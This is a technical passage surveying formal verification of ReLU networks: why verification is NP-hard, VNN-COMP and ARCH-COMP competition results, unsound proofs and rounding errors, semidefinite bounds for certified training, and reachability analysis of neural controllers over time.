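Landers and Doryab attribute the NP-hardness of verification to the growing number of linear pieces in a ReLU network, but a large number of pieces is not enough to make verification hard. The function $|x_1| + |x_2| + \dots + |x_n|$ has $2^n$ pieces, but its maximum over a box is easy to find because each term can be maximized separately.

The actual argument shows that a fast verifier could solve 3-SAT, a problem already known to be hard. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP consists of 3-SAT formulas rewritten as networks. The construction below is the same size as the benchmark's.

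Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" becomes the unit

$$\mathrm{relu}\bigl(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\bigr) = \mathrm{relu}(c - a - b),$$

which outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The first output of the network, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of all these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

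Inputs such as 0.5 could satisfy the units without being true or false. A second output excludes them:

$$y_2 = \sum_i \bigl(\mathrm{relu}(x_i) - \mathrm{relu}(2x_i - 1)\bigr).$$

Each term is 0 if $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. Checking whether such an input exists is an ordinary verification query. For a formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, the network needs only $c + 2v$ hidden units. A complete verifier that was fast on every network could solve 3-SAT quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

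A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have easy queries. In the 2026 competition, four tools solved all 100 of the benchmark's formulas, which have up to 100 variables.

### What the competitions found

VNN-COMP runs all entrants on machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. A query counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, with nine more in an extended track. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,575 solved queries, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092.

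The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries, or 94%. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used an AI coding tool, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8, to write Vibecheck in two months.

The overall percentage says little about any particular network. Almost a third of the regular queries come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of them. Its results on some of the other regular benchmarks vary widely:

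| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Queries | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | avoids aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | steers a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 | 100% |
| LSNC-ReLU | certifies the stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| cersyve | certifies the safety of control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | classifies photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
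| TinyImageNet | classifies small images | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| ViT | classifies images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its queries change only one pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but were much harder to verify, partly because the benchmark's designers removed the queries that a CROWN-like method could easily prove. On the traffic-sign benchmark, whose networks use units that output only two values, no tool proved any property, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries.

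A large run without such selection gives a better idea of how often a strong verifier fails to reach an answer. In tests for another benchmark, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to settle each of 60,000 robustness queries about six image classifiers. It failed on 5% of the queries overall and 14% for the worst network. The six networks had been trained to be easy to verify, so the failure rate may be higher for ordinary networks.

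The first four rows of the table are the control benchmarks in the regular track. The NN4Sys benchmark also includes five networks that choose the resolution of streamed video, as Pensieve does. The extended track had a cruise-control network and two variants of ACAS Xu. VNN-COMP has no separate category for policies trained by reinforcement learning, and its control networks are small, with at most six inputs in the table. Tools have still improved greatly on them. The original ACAS Xu runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

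### When the verifier is wrong

A user can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but normally has to trust a large program when a verifier reports a proof. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. On the sentence-classifier benchmark in 2026, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers and lost 12,900 for 86 errors, so its total was negative and it received a score of zero.

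Across the regular track, the organisers counted 94 errors for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck or PyRAT. The count includes cases where a tool reported a violation but failed to supply a valid counterexample, which is less dangerous than a false proof. Agate, a new tool, had 955 errors, and its developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug in the code that writes counterexamples.

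These counts can include false proofs, because the organisers usually learn that a proof is false only if another tool finds a counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody refuted ACT's claims, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most queries with counterexamples. They warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's 200 reported proofs need independent confirmation, because it made ten errors on other benchmarks.

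SoundnessBench tests directly for false proofs. It includes deliberately planted counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find, so certain properties are known to be false. α,β-CROWN made its only error on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT made eight of its errors there. SAT ReLU serves a similar purpose because its correct answers are known in advance.

Rounding can make a proof misleading even when the verifier has no bugs. Consider a network with one input $x$ between 0.9 and 1 and the output

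$$y = \mathrm{relu}(10^8) - \mathrm{relu}(x + 10^8) + 1.$$

In exact arithmetic $y = 1 - x$, so a verifier can correctly prove that $y \le 0.1$. But the common 32-bit number format represents only every eighth whole number around $10^8$. The computer rounds $x + 10^8$ to $10^8$, the two large terms cancel, and the network outputs 1 for every input in the region. Few real networks have such extreme weights, but small rounding errors matter when an output is close to the threshold.

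The order of additions also affects rounding and can differ between processors. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the 2025 competition with and without a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ for violations. The tolerance raised the error count from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, an openly unsound tool that bases its claims of safety on samples.

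For 2026, the organisers accepted a counterexample if its output came within 0.0001 of a violation, but did not use such a borderline case to penalise a tool that reported a proof. This probably explains why neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck lost points on the cruise-control benchmark, although they must have disagreed on at least one of its 50 queries. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples.

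A verifier can protect its limits from its own rounding errors by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers claim the tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. To cover the deployed network as well, the limits must allow for rounding by the hardware and software that will run it.

To guard against bugs in the search, proof-producing verifiers write out the cases and why none can contain a counterexample. For the worked example, the proof would list the three cases and their contradictions. In the case where both units are on, a counterexample needs $2x_1 > 2.5$, but the input limit gives $2x_1 \le 2$. A small separate program can use exact fractions to check that the cases cover every input and that each contradiction follows, regardless of how the verifier found them.

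Such proofs can become very long because they must include every finished case. A checked proof that assumes exact arithmetic does not account for rounding in the deployed network. VNN-COMP does not require proofs yet, but its organisers name this as a long-term goal.

### Which method to try first

A search for counterexamples should come first because it takes little compute and often settles the query. Of the regular queries that α,β-CROWN solved in 2026, 37% had a counterexample. The usual search starts from several points and follows the slope of the output towards a violation.

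If the search finds nothing, linear relaxation with optimised slopes is the natural next step. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple competition entry, uses only the search and this relaxation, and it solved 46% of the regular queries. It did much worse at proving properties of control networks, with proofs for 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties and none of the six in cersyve, while α,β-CROWN proved them all. An engineer verifying a policy should therefore expect to need branch and bound.

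α,β-CROWN is the best first choice for that if a GPU is available, given its results in both years. With only a handful of inputs, cutting the input region often works well, while policies that read images or long lists of sensor values usually need splits on the ReLU units. PyRAT's developers follow much the same rule. Without a GPU, nnenum is an option for small ReLU networks. It solved 183 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries on an ordinary processor, but with one error. For small networks that remain unsettled, Marabou or a mixed-integer solver is worth trying.

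A second verifier can help even if it is weaker overall. König ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers. In one group of 2,500 queries about handwritten digits, 1,913 were solved by at least one of the five CPU-based tools, but only 42 were solved by all five. Competition teams can tune their tools to the benchmarks in advance, so König's results are closer than competition results to what a new user would see.

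Before relying on a counterexample, the engineer should run it through the deployed software. For a proof, it helps to leave a margin for rounding error and to repeat the query with a verifier that uses a different method, since two tools that share a bound-propagation library could share a bug.

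## Proving a property over a large input region

A robustness proof for an image classifier usually covers a small neighbourhood of one picture, but a proof for a controller has to cover much more. To show that a drone stays in its safe region, an engineer typically has to prove some condition at every state in that region. Soletskyi and Dalrymple argue that the leading verifiers are badly suited to this because they rely on splitting and on linear bounds that take little compute.

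Linear bounds get looser as the region grows. In a region ten times as wide, the gap between a ReLU and the straight line above it can be ten times as large, and more units have input bounds that include both positive and negative values.

Splitting reduces the error, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the dimension $d$, for balls as well as boxes. A ball of half the radius has only $1/2^d$ of the volume, so in 40 dimensions it takes at least a trillion small balls to cover the large one, and this only halves the error. Soletskyi and Dalrymple tested several verifiers on random networks by computing bounds over the box where every input lies between $-1$ and $1$. All of them, including α,β-CROWN, began to struggle once the networks had 10 to 20 inputs and hidden units per layer.

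Their alternative is a bound tight enough to use on the whole region at once.

### The semidefinite bound

The bound comes from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*. It starts from an exact description of a ReLU unit with input $z$ and output $r$:

$$r(r - z) = 0, \qquad r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z.$$

The equation requires $r$ to be either 0 or $z$, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. No condition contains a term more complicated than a product of two variables.

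For the two-input network of the previous section, we can list the constant 1, the inputs and the unit outputs in one vector $v = (1, x_1, x_2, r_1, r_2)$ and put all their products in the matrix $P = vv^T$. Every condition is then linear in the entries of $P$. The equation for the first unit, for instance, becomes

$$P[r_1 r_1] - P[r_1 x_1] - P[r_1 x_2] = 0,$$

and the input limits become $P[x_1x_1] \le 1$ and $P[x_2x_2] \le 1$. The quantity to maximise is $P[1\,r_1] + P[1\,r_2]$.

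A matrix of the form $vv^T$ is positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues) and has rank one. The relaxation drops the rank condition, which is the only one that makes the problem hard, and keeps the rest. Because this allows more matrices, the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the original, so it is an upper bound. Standard solvers can find this bound in polynomial time.

We can find the answer for the example geometrically. The entries of any positive semidefinite matrix are the dot products of some set of vectors, so the relaxation in effect replaces each number with a vector. The constant 1 becomes a vector $\vec e$ of length 1, and the value of any other quantity is its vector's component along $\vec e$. In the real network, all the vectors point along $\vec e$ or directly against it, but the relaxation also lets them point in other directions.

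The ReLU equation now makes $\vec r$ perpendicular to $\vec r - \vec z$. The tip of $\vec r$ therefore lies on a sphere that has $\vec z$ as its diameter, with centre $\vec z/2$ and radius $|\vec z|/2$, so

$$\vec e \cdot \vec r \le \frac{\vec e \cdot \vec z + |\vec z|}{2}.$$

Adding this for the two units, with $\vec z_1 = \vec x_1 + \vec x_2$ and $\vec z_2 = \vec x_1 - \vec x_2$, gives

$$y \le \vec e \cdot \vec x_1 + \frac{|\vec z_1| + |\vec z_2|}{2}.$$

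The first term is at most 1. For the second, $|\vec z_1|^2 + |\vec z_2|^2 = 2|\vec x_1|^2 + 2|\vec x_2|^2 \le 4$, and the sum of the two lengths is largest when each is $\sqrt2$. Hence

$$y \le 1 + \sqrt 2 \approx 2.41.$$

This proves $y \le 2.5$ without splitting, whereas linear relaxation gave 3 and needed three cases. The vector relaxation can reach 2.41, when $\vec x_1 = \vec e$ and $\vec x_2$ is a unit vector at right angles to $\vec e$. The second input then has the value 0 but a square of 1, as if it were $-1$ and $1$ at the same time. This is impossible for a real input, so the bound is still above the true maximum of 2.

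The semidefinite relaxation gains by treating ReLU units jointly. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that for a single unit, the linear relaxation is tighter. They tested both methods on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, where an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1. On a four-layer network trained to resist attacks, the linear relaxation certified none of the images and the semidefinite one certified 82%. An attack succeeded on 9%, so no method could certify more than 91%. The semidefinite method took about 25 minutes per image, and the linear one took about five.

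### The Adversarial Spheres task

Soletskyi and Dalrymple wanted to train a network that has such a proof from the start. They used the Adversarial Spheres dataset, the two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 mentioned earlier. Each point is equally likely to lie on either sphere. The network $f$ has to output a negative number for the inner sphere and a positive one for the outer sphere. The safety property is

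$$f(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } |x| \le 1.$$

The property guarantees perfect recall on the inner class, so the network classifies every inner point correctly. If the inner points are dangerous states and a negative output is an alarm, the network raises an alarm for every dangerous state. A network that always outputs $-1$ also has this property, but its accuracy is only 50%. The task is therefore to maximise accuracy while preserving the property.

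Training a network first and verifying it afterwards did not work. Ordinary training left counterexamples inside the ball. When a network did become both perfect and safe, its weights had grown so large that neither the semidefinite bound nor α-CROWN (α,β-CROWN without splitting) could verify it.

### Turning the bound into a training constraint

Computing the semidefinite bound means solving a maximisation problem, which is awkward to repeat after every change to the weights. The dual problem is to find multipliers that prove an upper bound. Any valid set of multipliers proves one, so the maximisation doesn't have to be repeated.

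The two-input network shows how. For any positive number $t$,

$$\mathrm{relu}(z) = \frac{z + |z|}{2} \le \frac z2 + \frac{z^2}{4t} + \frac t4,$$

because $(|z| - t)^2 \ge 0$. This puts a parabola above the ReLU where linear relaxation puts a line. When we add the parabolas for $z_1$ and $z_2$, the products $x_1x_2$ cancel:

$$y \le x_1 + \frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2t} + \frac t2 \le 1 + \frac1t + \frac t2.$$

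The best choice, $t = \sqrt2$, gives $1 + \sqrt2$ again, but $t = 1$ gives 2.5, which is enough to prove the property. A training program can therefore use suboptimal multipliers, as long as they satisfy the dual conditions.

In general, write the conditions on $P$ as $\langle A_i, P\rangle = a_i$, where the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Extra variables turn the inequalities into equations. The output to be bounded is $\langle C, P\rangle + c$. For any multipliers $\lambda_i$, define

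$$S = \sum_i \lambda_i A_i - C, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \langle C, P\rangle = \sum_i \lambda_i a_i - \langle S, P\rangle.$$

If $S$ is positive semidefinite, $\langle S, P\rangle$ cannot be negative, and the output is at most $a^T\lambda + c$. Soletskyi and Dalrymple therefore minimise the classification loss over the weights $\theta$, the multipliers $\lambda$ and the matrix $S$, under the constraints

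$$a^T\lambda + c \le 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i A_i - C = S, \qquad S \succeq 0,$$

where $S \succeq 0$ means that $S$ is positive semidefinite. The weights also enter $A_i$, $a$, $C$ and $c$, so training can change the network to make the proof easier.

They solve this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which updates one group of variables at a time and penalises violated constraints. Let $s \ge 0$ be the slack in the first constraint and $E = \sum_i \lambda_i A_i - C - S$ the mismatch in the second. The method works on

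$$\text{loss}(\theta) - q\,(a^T\lambda + c + s) - \langle P, E\rangle + \frac{(a^T\lambda + c + s)^2}{2\rho} + \frac{\|E\|^2}{2\mu}.$$

Here $q$ and $P$ are multipliers for the two constraints, and smaller values of $\rho$ and $\mu$ mean heavier penalties. The loop has seven steps:

1. Find the best $\lambda$ by solving a system of linear equations.
2. Compute $\sum_i \lambda_i A_i - C - \mu P$, set its negative eigenvalues to zero, and use the result as the new $S$.
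3. Replace $P$ by $P - 1.6\,E/\mu$.
4. If $\|E\|$ is above a tolerance $\delta$, return to step 1 without changing the weights.
5. Set $s = \max(0,\ \rho q - a^T\lambda - c)$.
6. Replace $q$ by $q - \kappa\,(a^T\lambda + c + s)/\rho$, where $\kappa$ is a step size.
7. Take one gradient step on the weights, rebuild $A_i$, $a$, $C$ and $c$, and return to step 1.

The tolerance $\delta$ was the critical setting. With a large $\delta$, the estimated bound drifted from the true one and the finished network was unsafe. With a very small $\delta$, the program spent its time on the first three steps and hardly trained the network.

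Because the bound inside the loop is imprecise, Soletskyi and Dalrymple recomputed it for each finished network with a standard solver. That solver also has a tolerance, so $S$ may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. A strict proof would add to the bound the size of that eigenvalue times an upper limit on the sum of $P$'s diagonal entries. They do not report making this correction, and the omission matters if a bound is very close to zero.

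### What the trained networks achieved

Each network had two hidden layers, with three times as many units per layer as inputs. The largest had 40 inputs, 240 hidden units and about 20,000 parameters. All the listed networks passed the semidefinite check.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Training time (s) | Semidefinite check (s) | α,β-CROWN check (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.918 | 35 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.953 | 19 | 0.6 | 14.3 |
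| 8 | 0.934 | 22 | 3 | 106 |
| 9 | 0.930 | 22 | 2.4 | 508 |
| 10 | 0.969 | 48 | 2.4 | 7,484 |
| 15 | 0.914 | 64 | 13 | timed out |
| 20 | 0.930 | 206 | 10.4 | timed out |
| 40 | 0.918 | 1,209 | 163 | timed out |

Accuracy does not fall as the dimension rises. The two classes are equally common, and the network makes no errors on the inner one. An accuracy of 0.918 therefore means it misclassifies about 16% of the outer points, which is the false-alarm rate in the alarm example.

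Between 7 and 10 inputs, the time α,β-CROWN takes rises about eightfold with each added input and the six hidden units that come with it. At that rate, 15 inputs would take about eight years. The comparison favours the semidefinite bound, because training had shaped these networks to suit it. Soletskyi and Dalrymple also ran everything on an Apple M2 Pro chip, while α,β-CROWN works best on a large GPU. But at this growth rate, even a machine 100 times as fast could handle only about two more inputs in the same time.

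Results were much worse for box-shaped regions. Soletskyi and Dalrymple replaced the spheres with the surfaces of two nested boxes and required a correct answer everywhere inside the inner one. Accuracy fell from 0.986 with two inputs to 0.881 with three, 0.825 with four and 0.617 with five, even though the program trained for longer than it had needed for balls of similar dimension. At 0.617, the network misclassifies about 77% of the outer points. This is a serious weakness for control, because engineers usually set separate limits for each distance, angle and speed, and these limits form a box.

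### How the bounds grow with dimension

Soletskyi and Dalrymple also give a theoretical reason for preferring semidefinite bounds. They consider random networks in which the number of hidden units per layer, $h$, grows in proportion to $d$, and regions of radius $\varepsilon$. For a box, $\varepsilon$ limits the change in each input. They prove that the semidefinite bound stays constant as $d$ grows for a ball, and grows no faster than $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for a box. They also claim that linear bounds grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon d$ for both shapes, but this is wrong for balls.

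For one hidden layer without biases, adding the ReLU equations over all units gives $|r|^2 = r \cdot z$, so $|r| \le |z|$. The output is therefore at most $\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\,|x|$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which a weight matrix $W$ can lengthen a vector. The same inequalities hold in the semidefinite relaxation. For these random matrices, the factors approach constants as $d$ grows, while $|x|$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in a ball but reaches $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ at the corners of a box.

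This argument also shows that multiplying the matrix norms gives a bound that stays constant in $d$, without a semidefinite program. For the two-input network, the product is $\sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 \cdot \sqrt2 \approx 2.83$, which lies between the linear bound of 3 and the semidefinite bound of 2.41. Whether the semidefinite program is worth the extra computation therefore depends on how much tighter its bound is in practice.

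The error in the linear part comes from how the proof computes each unit's range. Each weight into a hidden unit is uniform between $-1/\sqrt d$ and $1/\sqrt d$. Over a box, the unit's input can reach $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or about $\varepsilon\sqrt d/2$. The proof uses this figure for the ball too, which replaces the ball with the box around it. Over the ball, the input can reach only $\varepsilon$ times the length of the weight vector, or about $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$ in any dimension.

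α-CROWN does use the smaller range. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, give its formulas, which are exact for the first layer over a ball. Putting the right range into the rest of the proof changes the constant term of the linear bound as follows:

| Region used for the unit ranges | Largest input to a unit | Constant term of the linear bound | With $h = 3d$ |
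|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the ball | $\varepsilon\sqrt d/2$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{dh}/16$ | about $0.108\,\varepsilon d$ |
| The ball itself | $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt h/(8\sqrt3)$ | $0.125\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$ |

If every lower line has slope ½, the remaining linear part adds only about $\varepsilon/6$, so the linear bound over a ball grows like $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

The semidefinite bound is still tighter in high dimensions, but its predicted advantage is much smaller after the correction. For $h = 3d$, the norm argument limits the semidefinite bound to about $0.91\varepsilon$. The corrected linear bound is about $0.96\varepsilon$ at $d = 40$ and $4.1\varepsilon$ at $d = 1{,}000$, whereas the uncorrected calculation gives a constant term of $4.3\varepsilon$ at $d = 40$. So the theory alone does not explain a large difference at the sizes used in the experiments.

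Soletskyi and Dalrymple compared the α-CROWN and semidefinite bounds with the highest output that a search could find, on random and trained networks. In almost all cases, the gap between the bound and that output was about ten times as large for α-CROWN as for the semidefinite bound. Training widened both gaps. These results come from running the programs, so the error in the proof does not affect them.

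### Cheaper and tighter bounds

Later work has tried to get the benefits of the semidefinite bound with less computation. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds one part of that bound to α-CROWN. Suppose $n$ units have inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ that together lie in a ball of radius $\rho$ around zero. Linear relaxation bounds each unit's output above by $z_i/2 + \rho/2$, so the constants add up to $n\rho/2$. But the absolute values of the $z_i$ can add up to at most $\sqrt n\,\rho$, so a total constant of $\sqrt n\,\rho/2$ is enough. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bound and improves the constant in this way, with only one extra parameter per layer.

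The largest network tested had 65,000 units and 2.47 million parameters, far too many for an ordinary semidefinite solver. On 200 images, SDP-CROWN verified 63.5%, averaging 73 seconds per image, while the product of matrix norms verified 47.5% and α-CROWN verified 2.5%. Attacks showed that no method could exceed 72.5%. On a small digit classifier, a full semidefinite relaxation verified 53%, SDP-CROWN 32.5%, and the product of norms 29%, so SDP-CROWN loses some of the full relaxation's tightness.

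Chiu and colleagues had retrained all these networks to keep their outputs from changing quickly. Without such training, SDP-CROWN's bounds can become very loose. A weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a second ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. This second ellipsoid can be far too large. The method in the 2026 paper on affine-image propagation keeps the tilted shape. It avoids the heavy computation of a full semidefinite constraint by using a simpler condition that is sufficient but not necessary. On five networks without the special training, it improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods. Both papers deal with balls around individual images, so it is still unclear how well the methods would work on a whole operating region.

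For boxes, the more urgent need is a tighter bound. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) adds the constraint that products of non-negative quantities are non-negative. This excludes the false solution that gave 2.41 for the two-input network, where the product $(r_1 - z_1)(r_2 - z_2)$ is about $-0.21$ although neither factor can be negative in a real network. The new bound is therefore strictly lower. On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden units, the method matched the exact maximum 95% of the time.

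To save computation, Zhang and colleagues replace the large matrix with the product of a two-column matrix and its transpose. The solver may then stop at a local optimum below the true bound, so the result needs a separate certificate before anyone can rely on it. Finding the certificate currently requires solving another full-size semidefinite program. They leave a faster search to future work, and it is not yet known how tight the bound is for large trained networks.

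Depth causes a different problem. Solvers for semidefinite programs work reliably when some matrix with only positive eigenvalues satisfies all the constraints. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, looked for such matrices when verifying networks with 20 units per layer, using arithmetic far more precise than usual. The solver finished at least 94% of the problems for networks of up to eight layers. At ten layers it finished 18% on one dataset and 26% on the other, and at 16 layers it finished none. Where it did finish at ten or more layers, practically no such matrices remained.

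Ueda and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the limits that earlier formulations impose on each hidden unit, and call these limits both unhelpful and harmful. But Raghunathan and colleagues found that without them, their bound failed to certify more than 90% of images. At least some networks may require a trade-off between tightness and numerical stability. Soletskyi and Dalrymple's formulation has no such limits, and their networks, with two hidden layers, are much shallower than those on which the solvers failed.

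### From a classifier to a policy

The spheres experiment leaves out most of what makes control difficult, because its network makes only single decisions. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suggest training a policy together with a second network that certifies its behaviour over time, such as a Lyapunov function or a supermartingale. The semidefinite bound would then have to cover both networks and a model of the environment. Handling forty inputs would still be a large advance, since the largest system in the earlier control work they cite is a six-dimensional quadrotor.

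The method can also protect only one of the two classes. The relaxation can treat any point inside a sphere as if it were on the sphere, by adding sideways length to its vector, so a bound for the outer sphere applies to the whole ball inside it. If training required a proof that $f \ge 0$ on the outer sphere, it would force $f \ge 0$ on the inner ball too, and together with the safety property this leaves only $f = 0$ there. A policy often has to avoid one set of states and act in another, and the dangerous set may surround the safe one. An engineer could cut the surrounding set into convex pieces and prove the property on each, but this brings back some of the splitting that the method was meant to avoid.

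Computation limits the size of the network. Each pass through the ADMM loop takes time proportional to $n^3$, where $n$ is the number of rows in the matrix, and training takes thousands of passes. The largest network needs at least 281 rows, one for the constant and one for each input and hidden unit. A network with ten times as many units would take about a thousand times as long per pass. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of full semidefinite methods at about 10,000 units, even for a single proof about a trained network.

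## Proving safety over time

Even a perfect bound on a policy's output covers only one decision. Suppose a system has a single state variable $x$, which the policy should keep near zero, and that

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the policy's action. Without any action, the state grows by 20% a step. A natural one-step property is that the policy always pushes towards zero, so $u$ is negative when $x$ is positive and the other way round. The policy $u = -0.1x$ has this property, but it gives $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t$, and the state still grows. The policy $u = -2.5x$ has it too, but overshoots. It gives $x_{t+1} = -1.3x_t$, so the state swings from side to side in ever larger jumps. Whether the state stays near zero depends on the closed loop, meaning the policy and its environment together.

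Proofs about the next state do not automatically combine into a proof about many steps either. Under the policy $u = -0.5x$, the next state is $x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t = 0.7x_t$, so states that start in $[-1, 1]$ move to $[-0.7, 0.7]$. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately finds that $1.2x$ lies in $[-1.2, 1.2]$ and $u$ in $[-0.5, 0.5]$, so it puts the next state in $[-1.7, 1.7]$. The next state could be 1.7 only if the policy output $+0.5$ at $x = 1$, but it outputs $-0.5$ there.

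The computed range is sound but wider than the range the proof started from. A proof for $[-1, 1]$ does not cover a state of 1.5, so the verifier has to start again from the wider range. The range grows by a factor of 1.7 at every step. After ten steps it is about $[-202, 202]$, while the true range has shrunk to about $[-0.03, 0.03]$.

### Following the reachable states

Reachability analysis computes a set for each time step that contains every state the closed-loop system can reach at that step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to the last step computed. To keep the sets small, the verifier has to track how the action depends on the state.

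Linear bounds on the network make this possible. Suppose a verifier shows that a neural policy stays within 0.05 of $-0.5x$ for every $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. Substituting this into the system gives

$$0.7x_t - 0.05 \le x_{t+1} \le 0.7x_t + 0.05.$$

The next state therefore lies in $[-0.75, 0.75]$, and the one after it in $[-0.575, 0.575]$. Here the verifier can stop after the first step because the new set lies inside the old one, so the state can never leave $[-1, 1]$.

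Physical systems also move between decisions. A typical digital controller reads the state every 0.1 seconds and holds its action until the next reading, while the state follows a differential equation. Many tools enclose the solution in a Taylor model, which is a polynomial in the starting state plus an interval that contains the error. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN, combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network. When these enclosures still grow too fast, the tools split the starting region and analyse each piece separately.

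ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying physical systems, has a category for neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools took to prove some of the properties.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden units | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
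|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 128 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | not proved | no result | not proved |

The quadrotor has the most state variables, but six of them start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach still had to split the starting region into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a region one hundredth as wide in each of the six variables whose starting values vary.

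The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, do the same task, and were both trained with reinforcement learning. Training updated the second controller's weights using whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified it in 2.3 seconds, compared with almost seven minutes for the first. A policy's training can therefore matter more for verification than its size.

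Spacecraft docking has simple dynamics, but no tool has proved its safety property. The permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear condition. A cart that balances a pole is difficult to verify because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second proof has to cover 500 decisions, and the errors accumulate. CORA completed this proof only with the starting region shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the volume.

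The set of solved problems hardly changed from 2025 to 2026, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. No network has more than about a thousand units. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as the training method only for docking and navigation, and many of the other controllers were trained to imitate a conventional controller.

Policies that read raw sensor data are harder still to verify. *Case Study* uses the tool Verisig on a racing car that steers directly from lidar distances. It proves that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one right-angled turn. The car could start anywhere in a range 20 centimetres wide, which the researchers cut into pieces of half a centimetre or less.

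With 21 lidar rays, Verisig verified ten of 12 controllers, including some with two layers of 128 units. With 41 rays, it could verify only a network with two layers of 64 units. For that network, the starting range was split into 100 pieces, which took 3.3 hours each on average. The researchers stopped two of them after 24 hours, so the proof doesn't cover the whole range. No attempt succeeded with 61 rays, far fewer than the 1,081 in a full scan.

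The verifier spent only about a tenth of its time on the network and most of the rest on the model of the car and its surroundings. When the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Speeding up only the neural-network part would therefore help little.

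### Induction over several steps

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed period, but k-induction can prove properties of runs of any length. For example, it can prove that the state in the scalar example, starting in $[-1, 1]$, eventually comes within 0.5 of zero. A solver looks for $k$ consecutive states, starting anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, that are all more than 0.5 from zero. For $k = 2$ it finds 1 and 0.7. For $k = 3$ it finds none, because the third state is at most 0.49 from zero. So no run, however long, can stay more than 0.5 from zero for three states in a row.

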